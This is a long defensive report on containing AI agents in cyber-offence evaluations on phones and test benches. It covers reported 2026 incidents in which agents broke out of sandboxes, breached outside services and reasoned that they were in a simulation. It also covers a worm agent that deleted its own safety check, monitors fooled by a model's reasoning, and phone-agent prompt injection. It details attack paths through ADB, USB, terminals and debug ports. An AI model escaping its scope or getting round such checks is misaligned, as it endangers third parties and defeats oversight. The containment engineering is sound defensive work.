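Anthropic first viewed its incidents as operational failures, but later experiments moved it towards viewing them as misalignment. In July it had accepted the models' stated belief that they were in a simulation. It later showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the same outputs without the preceding context, and they were much more likely to recognise a real system. That suggests the model in the incident had reasoned its way to the convenient conclusion that it was in a simulation. Anthropic still sees no sign that the models had goals beyond the assigned task or tried to hide what they had done.

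OpenAI also calls its agents' behaviour misaligned. It attributes this partly to training that rewarded agents for cheating and for probing their surroundings, and partly to an unusual combination of impossible tasks, very long runs and messages from other agents. AISI blames both its own design choices and the agents' persistence. Google, Meta and Irregular have put more weight on the misconfiguration. Irregular described Google's case as the same issue other laboratories had already reported.

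The operational and misalignment explanations are compatible, but they lead to different repairs. Anthropic believes its incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended, which seems right. OpenAI's case is harder to attribute to a configuration error, because its agents broke through a boundary the company had designed to contain them. Testers who see the problem as purely operational may fix one setting and trust the next model to behave, and those who see it purely as misalignment may leave a connection open while they wait for better training.

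### What the organisations changed

OpenAI removed Artifactory from the affected research environment. High-risk agents must now run in virtual machines behind two separate layers of network control, with no internet access through other services either. The company is also extending automated monitoring of its models' reasoning and actions. Severe alerts page staff at any hour, and teams are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false. OpenAI estimates that this system would have raised an alarm more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Such estimates are somewhat optimistic, because the system's designers already know what it has to catch.

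AISI now requires a specific justification for internet access and is building finer network controls for its ranges. It is adding monitoring that can block actions during a run, and checks that each task can be solved by the intended route. Irregular paused the affected tests, fixed the known faults and began writing a paper on safe testing practice with input from laboratories. According to Republic World's *Google Gemini Hacked 3 Companies in Cybersecurity Test*, Google said it had worked with its testing partner on changes to the partner's process, but the article does not describe the changes.

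Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) contains the most detailed rules. Anthropic follows these rules itself and has asked every organisation that tests its pre-release models with reduced safeguards to commit to them. By default, the agent's environment may connect only to the model's own interface, and the keys for that interface stay outside the environment. The testing organisation has to verify this before every evaluation. It should also have the model try to escape, under close human supervision and without internet access, and instruct it to stop and report if it succeeds.

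Partners must also confirm that a challenge is solvable in principle. Every prompt must list the permitted targets, actions and networks, and state limits as instructions. For example, it should say "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access", because the instruction still applies if someone has left a connection open, while the agent may reason from the false statement. During the run, a monitor must check the agent's reasoning, actions and network traffic against the permitted scope. If the agent goes outside the scope, the monitor alerts a person and ends the exercise.

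Some evidence, including the Opus 4.7 result, supports the rule on prompts. OpenAI also found in later tests that its agents' tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the system prompt and surrounding software of its public products. Both changed together, so the prompt's share of the effect is unknown. AISI's agents went outside the scope even though their prompt named systems that were off limits, so a clear instruction reduces how often the other controls are needed but can't replace them.

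Anthropic's new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour in tests. But a separate monitor that reads the model's reasoning after the run missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. A monitor that checks destinations against a fixed list is harder to mislead this way, so it makes sense to use one alongside a monitor that reads reasoning.

### How far the lessons apply to phones and boards

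All of these incidents began in software environments, and none of the reports describes an agent escaping through a phone, router or development board. Some of the causes would also apply to tests on physical devices, because an agent attacking a phone still works from a software environment that needs packages and tools. Other causes would be harder to deal with on a physical test bench.

OpenAI's agents replaced a trusted benchmark image in the cache of Artifactory, a shared service, with one that they controlled. The company found no evidence that anything ran the replacement. The store of firmware images that control computers use to reflash a rack of phones is a similar weak point. If an agent could write to that store, each reset could install the agent's changes instead of removing them. Giving agents a separate package store, with different credentials from the firmware store, would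 remove the most obvious route to the firmware images.

Anthropic's solvability rule is difficult to apply to real devices. Testers can check that a planted flaw works, but the phones in Irregular's FrontierCyber contain no planted flaws. Testers can at least tell the agent that reporting failure is an acceptable result, and confirm that the phone is running and reachable. They need to repeat that check throughout the run because a phone can crash halfway through an exploit, and several of the agents at Irregular went looking elsewhere after they failed to reach their intended target.

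A real phone also gives the agent conflicting signals about what is real, because the device, its apps and the servers they contact are genuine while the owner and the secret file may be invented. Anthropic admits that it had never tested a security exercise that both mixed signs of simulation and reality and could not be solved within its scope. That mixture is normal on a phone, so telling the agent that the whole exercise is a simulation would be wrong. It would be more accurate to identify the one physical device the agent may attack and state that every server, account and other device it finds is real and off limits.

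Live monitoring also has a gap when the target is hardware. Anthropic's monitor can block a command before it runs in the agent's environment, but an exploit already running on the phone can act without further commands, so stopping the agent does not stop it. An emergency stop has to end the run and cut the target device's power and network connections. If the phone has its own battery, cutting power to the charging cable will not turn it off.

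The default of allowing no connection except to the model would also need exceptions, at least for the control computer. If a test needs a text message or a callback, the tester is in much the same position as AISI, because the connection is open for a good reason but the agent may find other uses for it. For such exceptions, Anthropic first works out with the evaluator whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that leaves its scope. Doing this for a phone requires seeing the device's own traffic as well as the agent's commands.

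OpenAI's agents twice gained full control of the virtual machine around their sandbox, and later of a server underneath Artifactory. None of the reported tests involved a cable between a phone and its control computer, so the incidents give no direct evidence about that connection. Given what the agents did, though, testers should not assume that an agent will leave the control computer alone because its task is to attack the phone.

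## Experiments on the computer that controls the device

An agent that has taken over the target device could try to attack the control computer, which is connected to the device by a cable and must accept data from it. From the control computer, the agent could fake a success, spoil the next reset or reach any other device connected to the same computer. The published phone evaluations do not report whether any agent tried this, so the evidence comes from flaws in the software at each end of the cable and from experiments on related systems.

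### The links and what each side trusts

Most test benches connect the computer to the device through one or more of four links. One is a hardware debug probe, an adapter wired to a chip's debugging pins. It can stop the processor, read and change memory, and overwrite stored firmware.

| Link | What the device accepts | What the control computer accepts |
|---|---|---|
| ADB | Commands from any computer whose key it has approved | Files, command output and connection requests |
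| USB | The computer's choice of which functions to use | The device's own description of what it is |
| Serial console | Input from whoever holds the other end of the wire, unless it asks for a login | Text, including any control codes in it |
| Debug probe | Nearly any command, unless the maker has locked the pins | Reported memory contents and processor state |

The Android Open Source Project's *ADB Internals* describes three parts of ADB: a client that takes commands, a server on the control computer, and a program on the phone that carries the commands out. One server manages every phone connected to the computer, and according to Android Developers' *Android Debug Bridge (adb)*, any client can control any connected device. An agent that can run the client can therefore command every phone connected to that computer, not just the one it is supposed to attack.

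The phone checks the computer's identity, but the computer gets no proof of which phone it is connected to. When a computer connects, the phone sends it a random token to sign with a private key. If the phone recognises none of the computer's keys, it asks its user to approve a new one. The original description of this change to Android, hosted in copy by e Foundation, also lets manufacturers build company-wide keys into their phones. With a shared key, a laboratory would not have to approve each computer by hand, but anyone who copied the key from one control computer could command every phone that accepts it.

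In *android debug bridge (adb) reverse connection and directory traversal* (2022), the security researcher Imre Rad described two flaws that let a phone under an attacker's control attack a computer that connected to it over this link. The first let the phone write files to places on the computer that the user had not chosen, and the second let it open connections from the computer to other machines. In Rad's demonstration, which used two cloud servers in place of a phone and a PC, the second flaw gave the attacker an access token for the victim machine's cloud account. OSV's public vulnerability record *ASB-A-209438553* (2022) lists the file-writing flaw as high severity.

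Google released corrected tools in August 2022, about eight months after Rad's report, so an up-to-date control computer does not have these flaws. The flaws are still the best direct evidence that a phone can attack the computer through ADB. Rad warned that they mattered most to automated environments and malware laboratories, where people run untrusted Android software on purpose, and a test bench is a similar environment. ADB's source code is public, so an agent could also search it for new flaws.

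USB has a separate weakness that updating ADB does not fix. A USB device tells the computer what kind of device it is, and the computer acts on that description. *Authorizing (or not) your USB devices to connect to the system* (Perez-Gonzalez, 2007) explains that Linux by default authorises every device and makes its functions available at once. A device that presents itself as a keyboard can then send keystrokes to the computer.

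Eclypsium's *badcam now weaponizing linux webcams* showed in August 2025 that a device already plugged into a computer could be made to pose as a keyboard as well. The researchers did this with two Lenovo webcam models that ran Linux and did not check the signature on new firmware. They did not test a phone, but smartphones commonly have the Linux feature they used. An agent with full control of a phone's operating system might be able to use that feature without changing any firmware.

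A serial console carries only text, but terminal programs treat some sequences of characters as instructions, for example to change a colour, and a mistake in the code that handles them can let displayed text start a program. *"cat readme.txt" is not safe in iTerm2* (Nguyen, 2026) describes such a flaw in a popular terminal program. The official US record, NVD's *CVE-2026-41253 Detail*, adds that the attack needs a malicious file in the working folder, so it is less dangerous on a bench that copies no files from the device. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-72913 kitty* (2026) records a flaw of the same kind, rated high severity, in another terminal program.

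OpenAI's coding agent Codex found the iTerm2 flaw, so current agents can find flaws of this type. Testers can avoid most of the risk by saving console output as raw data and removing the control codes before anyone displays it.

With a debug probe, the bigger risk is that the agent reaches the software that drives the probe, often OpenOCD, a free program that connects debuggers to probes. OpenOCD's *Server Configuration* describes several network ports on which the program takes commands, and suggests that users may want to disable some of them for security. Fertser (2018), in *Bind to IPv4 localhost by default*, justified a related change on the grounds that access to OpenOCD basically allows arbitrary actions on behalf of the user running it. Testers who open a command port so that an agent can debug a crashed board are, in effect, also letting the agent act as that user on the control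 computer.

The debugger at the other end is usually GDB. According to GDB's security policy, its connection to a remote target is neither authenticated nor encrypted, and users have to secure it themselves. The developers expect most people to debug code that they wrote or trust, but a tester at a test bench is debugging code that he neither wrote nor trusts. They also note that a program can detect GDB and change its behaviour, so a tester who uses the debugger to look for leftovers from the previous run may miss them.

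### Text from a phone on the computer's command line

The clearest experiment on this boundary comes from research on agents that help people use their phones. A phone-agent framework is a program on a PC that lets an AI model operate a phone, for instance to send a message or find a restaurant. The framework takes a screenshot over ADB, the model decides where to tap or what to type, and the framework sends that action to the phone as an ADB command. *(A)I Sees What You Don't* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, July 2026) reports what a malicious app on the phone could do to this loop.

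The researchers tested seven attacks on five open-source frameworks, with 20 trials of each attack on each framework. The frameworks ran on a Windows 11 laptop and controlled a Pixel 4 and a Motorola Moto G100. Neither phone was rooted (modified to give the user full control). A trial of the attack on the laptop counted as a success if it opened the Windows calculator, a harmless stand-in for any other program.

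The calculator opened in 20 of 20 trials on each of four frameworks: AppAgent, AppAgentX, Mobile-Agent-v3 and MobA. All four failed for the same general reason. The model read text on the phone's screen, and the framework put it unchecked into a command for the laptop's shell, the program that interprets typed commands. The shell then treated part of the text as a separate command. Zhang and colleagues call this entirely preventable, because a framework can pass the text as a value that no shell interprets.

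The fifth framework, Open-AutoGLM, resisted the attack. The paper attributes this to the way the framework encodes text, while The Hacker News says it is because the framework passes arguments separately. Either would prevent the shell from misreading the text. The Hacker News found the unsafe shell call still in the affected projects' main code on 17 July, and their maintainers had not answered the researchers' private reports. The lead author knew of no use of these attacks outside a controlled setting.

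With 20 successes in 20 trials, the true success rate could be as low as about 86%, at 95% confidence. Zhang and colleagues present their figures as evidence that the attacks are feasible and do not estimate how often they would work in ordinary use. For containment, evidence of feasibility is nearly enough, because an agent needs to succeed only once.

The attacker in this study is an ordinary app that the phone's owner has installed, with no root access and no ability to change Android. It succeeds by misleading the AI model on the laptop, which copies out the text it sees. In a security test, the agent itself is the attacker, and it may gain far more control over the phone than this app had, including control of the software that answers ADB. But the control computer may run only fixed scripts, with no model to mislead. The study therefore can't predict how often an agent would break out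 of a test bench, but it does show that a common programming mistake is enough to turn text from a phone into commands on a computer.

A test bench has to turn the agent's requests into ADB commands. If its software makes the same mistake and builds them by pasting the agent's text into a shell command, the agent can take over the control computer without attacking the phone.

The study also showed that testers can't always rely on screenshots. Four of the frameworks saved each screenshot on the phone before copying it to the laptop, and the malicious app altered the image in between in 19 or 20 of 20 trials with each. MobA prevented this by sending the image straight to the laptop. That would stop an app, but an agent that controls the operating system can alter the image as the phone produces it.

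Text from the phone may also influence an AI model that operates the control computer or watches the phone's screen. In at least 18 of 20 trials, the six models that Zhang and colleagues tested could read text too faint for a person to notice. *Not an A11y* (Deivasigamani, Alvi and colleagues, 2026) studied two other frameworks, which rely mainly on the text descriptions that Android provides for screen readers. Text planted on the phone steered the controlling agent in 82% of attempts with one framework and 15% with the other. The two used different models, so either the framework or the model could explain the difference. A monitor that can stop a run should have at least one input that does not come from the phone.

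### A raw command line or a short list of commands

Testers can give the agent a raw command line on the control computer, which lets it read any file its account can read and run its own programs. Alternatively, they can have the agent send its requests to a command broker, a separate program that accepts a small set of commands with inputs of a fixed form, such as restarting the phone or delivering a file to the starting app. The broker checks each request, carries it out and returns the result.

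A well-written broker never passes the agent's text to a shell, which removes the fault found in the four frameworks. It also gives testers a complete list of the agent's requests. It protects less against data from the phone, which it still has to read. Interpreting the phone's replies in detail may add new flaws, so the broker should treat them as plain data with a maximum size.

*LoopHIL*, published in October 2026 by a team at the National University of Singapore, compares both kinds of access on real hardware. Its typed commands let an agent build and install firmware, set up a transmitter and read measuring instruments. Before a command reaches a device, separate code checks properties such as transmission power and frequency against limits in a configuration that the agent cannot change. If no command provides the analysis an agent needs, it can write a Python script, but the script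 runs in a sandbox without USB, serial or network access. Each run starts with a reset bench and an empty folder.

The team gave six models from Anthropic and OpenAI four radio tasks. Each model did each task once with the typed commands and once with an ordinary command line and the hardware attached.

| Task | Ordinary command line | *LoopHIL* |
|---|---|---|
| Transmit a steady signal | 4 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
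| Send and decode packets | 5 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Send packets by reflecting another transmitter's signal | 3 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| Get a commercial receiver to accept such packets | 1 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| All tasks | 13 of 24 | 19 of 24 |

The result most relevant to containment is that, in the first task, agents with an ordinary command line transmitted at up to about 19 decibels above the requested power, or roughly 80 times as much. The prompt had stated the level, and the agents had no reason to exceed it. Every run through *LoopHIL* used the requested power. Limits in code are therefore worth having even for an agent that is trying to cooperate.

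The higher completion rate is weaker evidence that restriction itself helps. *LoopHIL* also came with expert notes and tested tools for the hardware, which the other agents lacked, and the team ran each combination of model, task and type of access only once. The advantage also disappeared when the team added a second goal, reducing the device's power use, to the hardest task. Only one of six models finished with *LoopHIL*, compared with two of six without it. The team explains that the extra work used up the time budget and that changes to save power could disrupt the device's timing.

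*LoopHIL* derives some of its limits from settings declared in the device's firmware, which the agent writes. This gap would matter more with a hostile agent, which could declare false settings. An instrument could detect the false declaration, but perhaps only after the device had transmitted. A broker for security tests should enforce its limits with equipment that the agent cannot reprogram, such as a power switch on a separate controller.

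A broker also makes the test somewhat less realistic, even if it checks only the destination and amount of what the agent sends to the phone, and not the contents. The agent loses tools it would normally use to develop an exploit, such as a debugger attached to a crashing program. If it then fails, the reason may be a missing command rather than the phone's defences, and the artificially low score could leave the model with too few safeguards.

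A broker can make the test more realistic in one respect, though. ADB gives its user debugging powers that a malicious web page or an ordinary app lacks, so an agent with unrestricted ADB may start much closer to its goal than the challenge's designers intended. A broker can limit the agent to the access that the starting position includes. Testers could estimate what they lose by using a broker if they ran a sample of challenges both ways with the same model, as *LoopHIL* did with its radio tasks. They could then publish the difference.

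### Hardening the control computer

The first step is to give each target device its own control computer, cheap enough to throw away. An agent that takes over the computer then gains control of one phone, which it was probably going to control anyway. Virtual machines on a shared server would be easier to replace, but *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (Trail of Bits, August 2026) describes an AI agent that escaped from an ordinary virtual machine. A minimal virtual machine did contain the agent in the time allowed. Testers may find it worth adding one inside the separate computer, but not as a substitute for it. Scheduling across many devices then has to run on another machine that is not wired to any target device.

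The next step is to filter USB. On Linux, testers can set the computer to refuse new devices by default and authorise only the functions the bench needs. The computer then ignores a phone that suddenly presents itself as a keyboard or a network adapter. The filter must also allow legitimate changes, because a phone normally presents itself differently when it restarts into its bootloader, the program that starts the device and decides which operating system it may load.

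Perez-Gonzalez warns that anyone with suitable equipment can fake a device's description, and says that checking the declared type is about the worst way to identify a device. On a test bench, the tester already knows which phone is on the cable, so the filter only has to limit what the phone can do. A phone that falsely claims to be a plain ADB device should get only a plain ADB connection. The filter does not protect against attacks through that connection, such as the ones Rad found.

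Testers should then remove every credential that the control computer does not need. Rad's demonstration ended with a cloud access token because the victim machine held one, and OpenAI's research cluster also held secrets that its agents could read. The control computer needs an ADB key for its own phone, but that key should work on no other phone, and testers should replace it when they rebuild the computer. The computer should have no password for the firmware image store and no cloud login. It may need to place the flag on the phone, but it can then delete its own copy, and another machine can do the final check. Testers still need to review successful runs, because an agent that took over the computer could use ADB to look for the flag on the phone.

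The control computer also needs to be cut off from the farm's management network, which operators use to command all the benches. ADB and OpenOCD help a little because, by default, they accept connections only from the computer they run on. Arch Linux's *adb*, a copy of the tool's manual page, lists an option that makes the ADB server listen on all network interfaces instead, and Fertser's change gave OpenOCD its local default. These defaults don't block connections that start on the control computer, and one of Rad's flaws let a phone start such connections.

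Testers need a firewall on a separate device, because an agent that controls the control computer could change that computer's firewall rules. A supervising machine can open one restricted connection to the control computer to send instructions and collect logs, while the firewall blocks connections in the other direction. The supervising machine must treat those logs as hostile data, for the same reason that the control computer must treat data from the phone as hostile. The phone's Wi-Fi and cellular links need separate controls.

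Finally, testers should rebuild the control computer after every run from an image that the computer cannot alter. They should disconnect the phone first. Eclypsium's researchers note that a compromised camera can reinfect its computer even after the owner has wiped the disk and reinstalled the operating system, and a phone that an agent still controls could do the same if it stayed plugged in during the rebuild. It is safer to restore the phone from a different computer that does nothing else and holds no secrets. Testers should reconnect the phone to its control computer only after they have restored the phone and rebuilt the control computer. They also have to rebuild the computer used for the restore before it handles another phone, because it has been connected to a possibly hostile one.

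## Network and radio isolation: what standards and laboratory practice establish

A phone's radios work independently, so isolating the phone means blocking all of them, including those the test doesn't use. The published phone evaluations don't describe how to do this, so the evidence comes from radio rules, ordinary engineering practice, and a study that used virtual machines to test an AI-driven worm (a program that copies itself from machine to machine).

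### What a software switch guarantees

A phone's operating system has settings that turn off each radio. These are a reasonable barrier to an ordinary app, which normally lacks permission to end aeroplane mode, but they can't guarantee that the radios stay off once the agent controls the operating system. Testers should use these settings to reduce the phone's transmissions, but choose the physical measures as if every radio were on.

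Deleting a phone's saved Wi-Fi networks stops it from joining the office network automatically, but an agent could still join an open network, use a password it had found, or connect directly to another phone. On many development boards the antenna screws onto a connector, so a tester can replace it with a terminator, a small load that absorbs the signal. A phone's antennas are built into its body, so removing them means taking the phone apart, and its radios may still work over a very short distance afterward.

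Taking out the SIM card removes the phone's subscription, so it loses mobile data, text messages and ordinary calls. The modem still searches for cell towers, and in many countries it can still place an emergency call. Some recent phones, such as the iPhone Air, have only an embedded SIM, so the tester has to delete the subscription in software. The modem also runs its own firmware on its own processor, so an attack by radio could take over the modem while the phone's settings still show it as off.

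A phone can broadcast over Bluetooth without a subscription and without pairing with another device. Networks for finding lost phones depend on this, because strangers' phones pick up the broadcasts as they pass and report them over the internet. Some phones keep broadcasting for hours after they are turned off. NFC, the short-range link used for payments, reaches only a few centimetres, so distance is enough to isolate a phone unless it lies against another one in a rack.

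Wired links are simpler to isolate than radio links because software on a router cannot restore a connection once somebody has unplugged the network cable. The USB cable to the control computer has to stay connected, and it can carry network traffic as well as commands, so the control computer must not forward that traffic. Newer phones may also have ultra-wideband and satellite links. With so many radios, shielding the whole phone is safer than relying on a list of them.

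### Shielded boxes and a worked example

A shielded box is a metal enclosure with conductive seals around the door. Its maker states in decibels (dB) how much it weakens a signal. Every 10 dB of shielding cuts the signal's power to a tenth, so an 80 dB box lets through one part in a hundred million. Benchtop boxes commonly have ratings between about 60 and 100 dB.

A shielded box's rating applies to particular frequencies with the door closed, and a box that blocks signals well at 900 MHz may leak more at the 5 GHz used by Wi-Fi. The engineering association IEEE has a standard, 299.1, for measuring enclosures between 10 centimetres and 2 metres across, which helps buyers compare ratings. Every cable that enters the box needs a filter, because an unfiltered cable picks up the signal inside and radiates it outside.

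How much attenuation a shielded box must supply depends mostly on the nearest receiver. Suppose a phone inside transmits at 900 MHz with 200 milliwatts (23 dBm, or 23 dB above one milliwatt), the usual maximum for a 4G handset, and a base station can use a signal of −100 dBm or more. The box then has to supply 123 dB minus whatever the signal loses on the way to the base station.

| Nearest receiver | Loss over the distance | Attenuation needed |
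|---|---|---|
| Test base station on the next bench, 1 metre away | 31.5 dB | About 92 dB |
| Indoor mobile cell, 10 metres away | 51.5 dB | About 72 dB |
| Outdoor mast, 500 metres away | 85.5 dB | About 38 dB |

An 80 dB box is comfortably enough for the mast, even after adding about 15 dB to the requirement for the mast's better antenna, but it is about 12 dB short for equipment on the next bench. The tester could move the benches four metres apart, which would be barely enough, or put the neighbouring equipment in its own box, which would leave a wide margin. A margin is needed because these losses assume open space, and a real room reflects signals. Phones on older 2G networks can also transmit ten times as much power at this frequency, which adds 10 dB to every figure in the last column.

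A phone that shows "no service" inside the closed box is receiving too little signal from the masts to use them. Phones normally transmit to a mast only after picking up its signal, so "no service" suggests that the phone isn't transmitting to one. But an agent that controlled the modem might transmit anyway. To check that the box blocks outgoing signals, testers have to make a device inside it transmit at full power and measure the signal outside.

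Shielding does not isolate two devices in the same box from each other, so each box should hold one target device. This will become harder to arrange because Irregular plans challenges on embedded systems in which the attack surface includes companion apps and nearby systems, and all of that equipment would have to share a box.

### The wired network, step by step

The most detailed public account of containment for an attacking agent is *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, a University of Toronto paper by Guan, Blanchard and colleagues. The team built a worm that uses a language model to work out a different attack for each machine it encounters. They released it 15 times, for seven days each, on a network of 33 virtual machines with known weaknesses. On average, it gained full control of about 23 machines and copied itself to about 20. The team observed no breach of containment.

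Their main principle is that the controls must run where the agent cannot reach them. They ran the controls on the host beneath the virtual machines. On a physical test bench, the controls run on the separate firewall, and the design has six steps.

1. Give each test bench its own network, on its own port of the firewall. The rules should identify a bench by that port and not by the address in its packets, which the device writes itself. In a review after the experiments, Guan and colleagues found that one of their rules relied on addresses. A machine under the worm's control could have forged one and sent packets to a few services on the host, though it could not have received replies.
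2. Block all traffic between benches. The Toronto machines could reach only others in the same experiment.
3. Give the firewall no default route, which is the instruction that sends traffic for unknown destinations towards the internet. Removing the route from the phone alone is useless, because an agent that controls the phone can put it back.
4. Allow only named destinations, and write separate rules for IPv4 and IPv6, the two addressing systems in use on the internet. The worm could have switched IPv6 back on inside a machine, but the host dropped every IPv6 packet that tried to leave.
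5. Answer name lookups from a local list, and never pass unknown names to an outside server. A lookup can itself carry data out, since the agent chooses the name. A local list also ensures that a fictional company's domain leads to the test bench, and not to a real company with the same name, as happened in several of the 2026 incidents.
6. Test the result from the target device before every run, and let the run start only if the test passes.

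The fourth step needs the most care, because web traffic is usually the exception that testers allow. The Toronto firewall let web requests through to a proxy, which answered them from a store of pages and packages the team had filled beforehand. If an operator had accidentally cleared one routing rule, the requests would have bypassed the proxy. The team also blocked outgoing internet traffic from the servers, and a watchdog program checked the routing rule every minute.

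The agent altered or removed two controls within the worm's reach, which supports the principle. The worm's code included a list of addresses it must not attack, and on several occasions the agent found the list and removed the address it wanted. Another check stopped the worm from starting outside a virtual machine. An early version gave false alarms on two operating systems, and the agent deleted the check from its new copies because the check was getting in the way of the task. Guan and colleagues had never treated either control as a security boundary, but the deletion suggests that a faulty safeguard is especially likely to attract an agent's attention.

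In the sixth step, the phone should try to reach an outside address over IPv4 and IPv6, an outside domain name, the neighbouring bench and the management network, and every attempt should fail. With the box closed, it should also scan for mobile masts, Wi-Fi networks and Bluetooth devices. It must then reach one permitted destination, because a dead cable would also make the earlier attempts fail. The firewall's log should show the blocked attempts, so that the result doesn't depend only on the phone's output.

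Seven days without incident don't show that the same design would contain a stronger agent. The worm ran on an open-weight model small enough for a single graphics processor, and it attacked only applications and operating systems, not the software that separates virtual machines. OpenAI's agents, by contrast, found zero-days in the package store that served them. But that store had an internet connection, while the Toronto proxy had none during the runs, so an agent that broke into the proxy would still have been offline. Testers can likewise keep a proxy offline during runs, whatever model they are testing.

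### What phones need from outside

The Toronto team could run everything offline because it controlled every machine. Phones depend more on their makers' services. An erased iPhone has to contact Apple before anyone can use it. Apps come from a store, and some of them check with Google's or Apple's servers that the phone is genuine and unmodified. A test that starts with a text message also needs a mobile network to deliver it.

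Much of this can happen before the agent starts. The testers restore the phone, connect it to the internet, activate it, install the updates and apps, disconnect it and then begin the run. The Toronto team likewise filled its store of packages, switched the proxy to offline mode and then launched the worm. This order is safe only if the phone is clean when it goes online, and it doesn't help with services the phone needs during the run. There are three main options for those services.

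| Option | Works well for | Main limit | Remaining way out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local copy of a service | Packages, web pages, app files | Cannot imitate replies that only the maker can sign | None, if the copy has no outside connection |
| Private test base station | Text messages, calls, mobile data | Leaves out the carrier's own filters and settings | Leaking radio signals; any internet link behind the base station |
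| Narrow proxy to the real service | Activation, integrity checks | Often cannot read the encrypted traffic it passes | The real service, and anything reachable through it |

Local copies are the safest option where they work, but they often fail because the phone checks the server's identity. The Toronto proxy could read encrypted web traffic only because the team had installed its own certificate on every machine. The team had missed the certificate store inside one container, where downloads failed until the agent worked out the cause and switched to unencrypted connections. On a phone, many apps accept only their maker's certificate. A tester could modify the phone to accept another, but the agent would then be attacking a phone with weaker defences than the one sold.

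A private test base station consists of a small radio and a computer running mobile network software. The testers make their own SIM cards for it, so the phone treats it as its home network. Text messages go from the computer to the phone without passing through a public network. Irregular's challenge accepts picture messages (MMS) as well as plain texts. For picture messages, the testers must also supply a server from which the phone downloads the picture over mobile data.

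The agent may take over the computer behind the base station, just as it may take over the control computer, so the base station's computer should have no internet connection and serve only one bench. The test might also make an attack look easier than it is, because a carrier might block a malformed message that the test network delivers. Services such as iMessage look like text messages to the phone's owner but travel over the internet, so a private base station does not replace them.

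A narrow proxy is the weakest of the three, and testers should use it only for services they cannot copy or finish using beforehand. If the proxy cannot decrypt traffic, it can filter only by destination, and large companies run many services at the same addresses. It also resembles the package store that failed at OpenAI. The proxy should accept one fixed kind of request, limit the size and number of requests, and close when the phone no longer needs it.

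### Radio licences in the United States and the United Kingdom

Setting up a base station usually requires permission from the radio regulator, which in the United States is the Federal Communications Commission (FCC). The FCC issues experimental licences for tests, but it requires none when a device operates entirely inside an anechoic chamber or a Faraday cage (FCC, 2013). An anechoic chamber has walls that absorb radio waves, and a Faraday cage is an enclosure of conducting material, such as a shielded box.

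Outside such an enclosure, the purpose of the test doesn't affect whether an operator needs a licence. According to the law firm Fish & Richardson's summary, *Regulatory Alert New FCC Rules Require Part 5 Experimental Licenses*, an operator needs one unless the device complies with the existing rules. Earlier rules had accepted a reasonable belief that the device was designed to comply. An agent that takes over a router might change its frequency or power, and in the *LoopHIL* experiments even cooperative agents transmitted at up to 80 times the requested power. A laboratory with an unshielded bench therefore can't assume that a device that complied when it was sold will still comply during a test.

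The US exception requires the operation to be "fully contained" but gives no figure in decibels. Opening the door during a run would break that containment, so a door switch that cuts the base station's power would be a cheap precaution. Laboratories that cannot work inside a box need a licence. The FCC's *Experimental Radio Service*, a guide to the rules, explains that a conventional licence used to cover only one experiment or a closely related series, and that the 2013 reform added new types, including a program licence.

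The UK has a numerical limit. Ofcom, the UK regulator, authorises radio use by granting licences or exempting equipment from them, as its *Updating Wireless Telegraphy Licence Exemptions* (2025) explains. The exemption most relevant to a shielded bench is in the *Wireless Telegraphy (Testing and Development Under Suppressed Radiation Conditions) (Exemption) Regulations 1989*. It covers equipment that cannot interfere with anything outside the premises "under all reasonably foreseeable operational conditions". If a test invites an agent to take over a phone, the phone transmitting at full power is surely foreseeable, so testers should choose a shielded box that can contain that signal.

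The regulations also list permitted frequencies and field strengths. Between 467 and 960 MHz, the limit is 30 dB above one microvolt per metre, measured at 30 metres. In open space, the 200-milliwatt phone from the earlier example would produce about 98 dB on the same scale at that distance, so the box has to remove at least 68 dB. An 80 dB box would meet the limit, but in the earlier example it was about 12 dB too weak to hide the phone from a base station on the next bench. The limit exists to prevent interference, and a signal too weak to interfere with other equipment may still carry data.

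Users must also take the measurements needed to show that they comply, and failing to do so is an offence. The 1989 regulations set the limit at a distance from the equipment, while Ofcom's *Innovation and Trial licensing guidance* sets it at a distance from the boundary of the premises. A laboratory that meets the limit at 30 metres from the box satisfies the stricter reading.

The 960 MHz ceiling excludes most of the frequencies that modern mobile networks use. In October 2025 Ofcom decided to raise it to 275 GHz, as reported in ISPreview's *5G on Aircraft and 5.8GHz for UK FWA Broadband* (2025), and planned to phase in its changes over the following 12 months. The first phase took effect on 29 April 2026, but Ofcom's *Licensing updates* (2024), a page it keeps current, does not list the higher ceiling in that phase. Laboratories should confirm that the higher ceiling is in force before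 relying on it.

Until then, a laboratory can apply for a temporary licence through Ofcom's *Innovation and trial licensing*, which offers access to any band from £50, subject to availability and coordination with other users. These licences are non-commercial, so a company that sells evaluations should ask whether its work qualifies. A permanent installation can use a Shared Access licence. The low-power version allows as many base stations as the user needs within a 50-metre radius, according to Ofcom's *Enabling wireless innovation through local licensing*. The phones are less of a problem, because Ofcom's *Mobile terminal licence exemption regulations update* (2025) extended an existing licence exemption for handsets to 5G in all mobile bands from 24 March 2026.

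A licence to transmit outside a shielded enclosure does not isolate the devices under test. An unshielded phone on a licensed private network can still reach public masts, the office Wi-Fi and nearby Bluetooth devices.

### A signed-in account as a way out

An agent can still get out through an account when all of these measures work as intended. *WeWorm* (2026), published in September by the security company Calif, shows how. Working with AI, Calif's team found a memory-corruption flaw in the calling feature of WeChat, the Chinese messaging and payment app. They used it to build a worm that spreads by calling people. The worm followed fixed code and was not an AI agent, so the case is evidence about accounts, not agent behavior.

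Calif demonstrated the worm on three phones. A Pixel 10a called an iPhone 17e and took over its WeChat account while the phone was still ringing. The iPhone's account then did the same to a second Pixel 10a, again without anyone answering. An attacker has to be on the victim's friends list, but that is a weak defence because the worm can call the friends of every account it takes over.

On a test bench, the calls would look like normal use of the app. The phone contacts WeChat's servers, which the testers have to allow to test WeChat. The servers then connect the call to a friend, who may be anywhere in the world. Testers can't use destination-based firewall rules to distinguish a call to the next test phone from a call to a stranger, and a shielded box doesn't stop the call if the app's traffic leaves by an approved route.

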